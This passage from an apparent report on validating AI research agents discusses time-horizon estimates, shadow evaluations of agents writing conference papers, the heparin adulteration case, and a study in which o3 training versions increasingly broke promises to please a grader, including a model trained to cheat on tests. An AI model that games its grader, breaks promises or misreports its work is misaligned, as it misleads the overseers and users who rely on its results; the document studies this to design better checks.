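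The gene-screening company would need about a year for its accuracy study, because the study takes at least 80 laboratory tests and the company's laboratory can test 20 genes per quarter. The trial that Burugupalli and colleagues plan for VITAL would take 12 to 18 months. By the time it ended, agents on the market would have horizons 10 to 32 times as long as those of the agents it began with.

The real pace may be slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. ErnestScribbler found METR's doubling time stable under re-analysis, but could not test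 whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time. Even if horizons doubled only once a year, most users would be about to replace an agent by the time a year-long study of it ended.

The evidence about an old model remains valid when a new one is released. A company can keep using the version it validated for as long as the provider offers it, or indefinitely if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers. It gives up some performance in return for a known error rate, which is worthwhile if wrong results are expensive.

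If the company does want each new model, it could finish the blanks, planted effects and repeated runs within days of a release, because they need only computing time. The laboratory tests take a year, but every list goes through them anyway, so the company can count the results from normal use towards the new model's validation. Until it has 80 results, it should treat the new model's accuracy as unknown and commit no more money to a gene than the laboratory test costs. Neither the laboratory test nor a proof checker needs revalidation when the model changes.

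### Reference values for open questions

A chemist can usually make a sample with a known correct result by weighing a drug into fillers. This is harder for a quantity such as dietary fibre, which is defined largely by the procedure used to measure it, but chemists can at least agree on the procedure before they begin.

Evaluators of agents can do the same for closed questions by planting an effect or withholding the result of a calculation. In open research, the agent must also decide what would count as an answer. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a proposed solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

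*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used expert judgment instead of reference values. The team found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. The team gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, but not the paper or its findings. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to graphics processors and the open web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

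| Criterion | Personas | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty servers and compiled complete manuscripts. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but they dropped them after weak tests on small data they had made up or picked by hand. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

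The team repeated the question about changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a dataset with a real change, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Otherwise it made many of the same mistakes, including running underpowered experiments and failing to contribute anything new. So the failures probably aren't due to one model or scaffold, although the team didn't repeat the personas question.

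METR has seen a similar weakness. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Expert graders can find faults that comparing results with a reference value would miss. In the run about changed data, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model. When none worked, it concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". An auditor could have traced every number in the agent's paper to its source and still missed the problem. The original findings were also unpublished, so the agent couldn't have copied them.

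Grading measures whether a paper meets the standard of a conference, not whether each claim is true, which is what the experts who checked Kosmos's statements tried to determine. Graders also judge that standard imprecisely. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The authors who graded papers in the shadow evaluations knew far more about the questions than typical reviewers, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

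The graders also had no good paper for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues observe that the agents rejected every draft in their self-reviews, so nobody can tell whether the agents recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. The same is true of the human graders. A chemist would include a sample that ought to pass, which here could be a paper on the same question by another human team, with the authorship of both papers hidden.

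Two cases are also too few to estimate a success rate. Before the runs, twelve collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate was right, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time. Even an agent that succeeded three times out of four would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 30%, the team would need nine rejections in a row. Each attempt takes an unpublished paper, a willing author and days of review.

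The logs are more informative than the two verdicts, because the same errors of judgment appear in the logs of every run. Interpreting them also takes judgment, and some collaborators blame a lack of creativity while others blame poor reasoning. The team discloses that several core members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. It also could not test Claude Fable 5, whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited, and both companies have since released newer models.

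A company with an open question can still test the agent separately on the parts that have right answers. It can check whether the agent finds planted effects, handles missing data properly and reports no effects in blanks, and leave only the choice of question and design to experts. The experts should write down what would settle the question before they see the agent's answer, so that they can't adjust the standard to fit it.

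### Samples that resemble those in the study

In chemistry, the manufacturer keeps each batch of tablets similar to the last by using the same recipe. If it changes the recipe, the laboratory has to consider revalidating its method.

Research questions are new almost by definition, but a validation study can still apply to a new question that falls within the range it covered. The tablet assay works on a batch that nobody has measured before because the fillers are the same and the content lies within the validated range. Similarly, if the gene-screening agent is used on a disease that was not in its validation study, the study is still fairly good evidence as long as the data come from whole tissue, with 20 to 500 people per group. A general research agent that designs a battery one day and analyses an election the next has no such range, and good results on the first task are little evidence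 of how well it will do the second.

The range also shifts over time, because people give better agents longer tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that determined its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, from around the same month, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

Longer tasks make reference values more expensive to obtain. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of human time, which alone would easily cost more than a million dollars. If the tasks have to keep pace with horizons that double every 3.6 months, a comparable set a year later would take about 32,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work.

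A company that uses an agent for one purpose can avoid much of this burden. It can plant effects in last quarter's data instead of a fixed collection, so that the test samples change along with the real ones. It should also check before each run that the new task falls within the stated range. If it doesn't, the validation study doesn't support the result, and somebody has to validate the finding itself.

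### Heparin and the test that an adulterant could pass

A drug does not react to a chemist's intention to measure it, but the people who sell it may. Milk sellers, for example, added melamine to their milk to raise its reading on the nitrogen test. In the heparin case, the weak point was an official test of how well the drug worked.

Manufacturers extract heparin mainly from pig intestines. Its chains vary from animal to animal, and no laboratory can determine their full structure. The official standards therefore relied mainly on potency, which is how strongly a sample slows clotting compared with a reference. Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues (2019) explain in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* that this approach was based on the assumption that anything mixed into heparin would lower its potency.

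In 2007 and 2008, some batches of heparin caused severe reactions that resembled anaphylaxis. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives a total of 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, while Devlin and colleagues put the deaths in North America alone at more than 100. The batches contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a compound related to heparin that also slows clotting, so adulterated heparin could pass the potency test.

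Chemists had characterised the compound by June 2008, according to *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization*. It does not occur in nature, so they concluded that the contamination was deliberate. A later laboratory study, *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, compared raw with finished heparin and concluded that somebody had intentionally added the contaminants in the first steps of preparation. *Quantitative Analysis of Impurities in Unfractionated Heparin of Bovine Origin* suggests that the lack of specific tests may have created the opportunity.

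The US pharmacopoeia then added two orthogonal tests. Nuclear magnetic resonance shows how a molecule's atoms are arranged, and capillary electrophoresis separates molecules by how they move in an electric field. They can detect the adulterant at about 0.5% and 1%, respectively. The pharmacopoeia later replaced electrophoresis with a form of liquid chromatography that separates contaminants better. It also set limits on the mix of chain lengths, partly to stop manufacturers from blending failed lots into good ones. Devlin and colleagues warn that these tests mainly target one adulterant and might miss another.

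### Training that favours the grader

With agents, this can happen without anyone cheating. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's output, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader usually rewards what users want, a model that aims to help users behaves the same way as one that aims for high scores, so training can't select one over the other.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The team then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. A model indifferent to the grader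 should not break the promise more often just because the grader would reward it.

They applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader described as rewarding completion | Grader described as rewarding honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
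| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader much more closely. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while the balance between other parties, such as users and developers, changed relatively little. The team also measured an open-weight model that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

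The results show that the premise can fail through training alone. We can't infer from them how strongly a current research agent favours its grader, because the o3 versions were never products, the model dates from 2025, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and Kirgis and colleagues consider it increasingly infeasible to hide a test from a capable model.

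Blind tests help if the agent would behave differently when watched, and new tasks prevent it from repeating memorised answers. But the adulterated heparin would have passed however many blind samples were tested, because the test measured clotting and the adulterant, like heparin, slows clotting. Similarly, if a judge rewards confident writing, an agent trained to score well with that judge will write confidently on every new task, whether or not it knows that the task is a test.

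A measurement based on a different principle helped with heparin. For the gene-screening agent, the laboratory test is such a measurement, since a cell's response doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent's report was. The company also has to keep such checks out of the agent's training and the company's own tuning. If it rewrites the prompt until the agent passes, the check becomes another grader. Orthogonal checks for agents will have the weakness that Devlin and colleagues describe, because each is designed to find a fault that somebody has thought of. Devlin and colleagues suggest comparing a heparin sample's whole spectrum with a library of spectra from genuine samples, which can reveal an unknown contaminant. A company could similarly compare an agent's logs with those of earlier sound runs and have a person read the most unusual ones.

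The company could also run a simpler version of the o3 experiment by giving the agent the same data twice, telling it once that reviewers value new genes and once that they value caution. A large difference between the two lists would be a warning, but finding no difference would prove little, because a capable model may recognise a preference in the prompt as a test. This is partly why Højmark and colleagues changed their models through training instead of instructions.

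### A person who answers for the result

In regulated chemistry, the law requires a responsible person, such as the study director who signs a Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) report. An AI agent can't take legal responsibility by signing a report, so responsibility has to fall on whoever uses the agent.

Finding someone to sign for an agent's results is easy, but the signature is useful only if that person could have discovered that a result was wrong. A study director in chemistry doesn't repeat every measurement, but can rely on validated procedures, raw data and an independent audit. When an agent's validation study no longer supports its results, the person who signs has to examine each finding.

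*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how quickly agents can produce more work than researchers can readily check. Groups of coding agents were given a field or topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making useful progress. Within weeks they had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs on five subjects, including optimization, thermodynamics and catalysis. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the work they had checked. That result is more favourable than those of the shadow evaluations, but the fields were more theoretical and there were no outside graders. They estimate that a full review would take them months.

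They argue that every publication system assumes an author who has checked the work and answers for it, with reviewers giving it a second check. More reviewers can't make up for an author who hasn't checked. They also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Of those whose work AI speeds up, 46% lose over a quarter of the time they gain to checking its output.

How much a company releases under somebody's name should depend on how much people can review. Suppose an agent writes ten reports a week and a careful review takes two days. One person can answer for two or three of them. The company can slow the agent down, hire three more reviewers, or release the remaining reports marked as unreviewed. Gusev and Bernal Neira did something close to the last option. They published the agents' output unedited and stated that they don't claim all of it is correct or new.

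It also matters who signs. Experts interviewed by Burugupalli and colleagues said that accountability can't rest with technical teams alone. For the gene-screening agent, the best person to sign is probably whoever decides whether to spend the $400,000 on laboratory tests, because that person has the most to lose from a bad list. An engineer may still have to explain the logs.

### Validation as paperwork

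A researcher could accept all of this and still object to the time that plans, logs, audits and signatures take. People who have to produce them may also start to care more about complete files than about correct results. Critics of GLP similarly argued that good records don't guarantee good science.

Regulators have accepted part of the objection. In February 2026 the FDA issued *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance for makers of medical devices. Manufacturers had asked for a more iterative approach to validating their production and quality software, including AI tools. The FDA now recommends that validation be no more burdensome than necessary to address the risk, and that companies use the logs their software already keeps instead of paper copies and screenshots. *FDA's CSA Guidance Is Final* (2026), in the trade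 publication Bioprocess Online, says the guidance moves away from uniform validation and reduces unnecessary documentation. The change is evidence that some of the old paperwork was not worth the effort, though neither document measures how much. The guidance doesn't apply to laboratory methods or to research.

The guidance bases the effort spent checking software on what would happen if the software failed. In one of its examples, a program orders materials and sends them to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. A mistake by the program would cause problems but probably not endanger anyone, so the risk is intermediate. If the program also performs the final check, the same mistake could reach the product, and the risk is high. A spreadsheet that only records temperatures needs little testing, while one whose formulas decide whether a process worked may need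 much more.

The same scale applies to research agents. As long as the company tests every gene on the list in the laboratory, a plan, an automatic log and a modest set of blanks are probably enough to validate the agent. If it stopped testing the genes, validation would require far more evidence.

Most of the gene-screening company's expense is laboratory work rather than paperwork. The 80 tests in its accuracy study cost $1.6 million. If the agent is right about 24 of the genes, those genes are worth $2.4 million to the company, which more than covers the tests. If the agent is right about only eight, the company loses $800,000, but it would have lost the same amount more slowly by using the agent without a study.

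Scaling effort to risk can also miss failures that no one foresaw. The FDA asks companies to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones. Before 2008 the standards for heparin did not account for an adulterant that slowed clotting, so a company that matched its testing to the known risks would probably have missed it.

The guidance does allow unscripted testing, in which testers look for faults without following written steps. They may start from past failures or use the software in unexpected ways. This suits agents well, because training or tuning can adapt an agent to a fixed script. The gene-screening company could give one tester a day each month to try to make the agent report a false gene. A short record could include the tester's name, the date, a summary of what the tester tried, any faults and how the company dealt with them, and a conclusion about whether the agent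 is still fit for its purpose.
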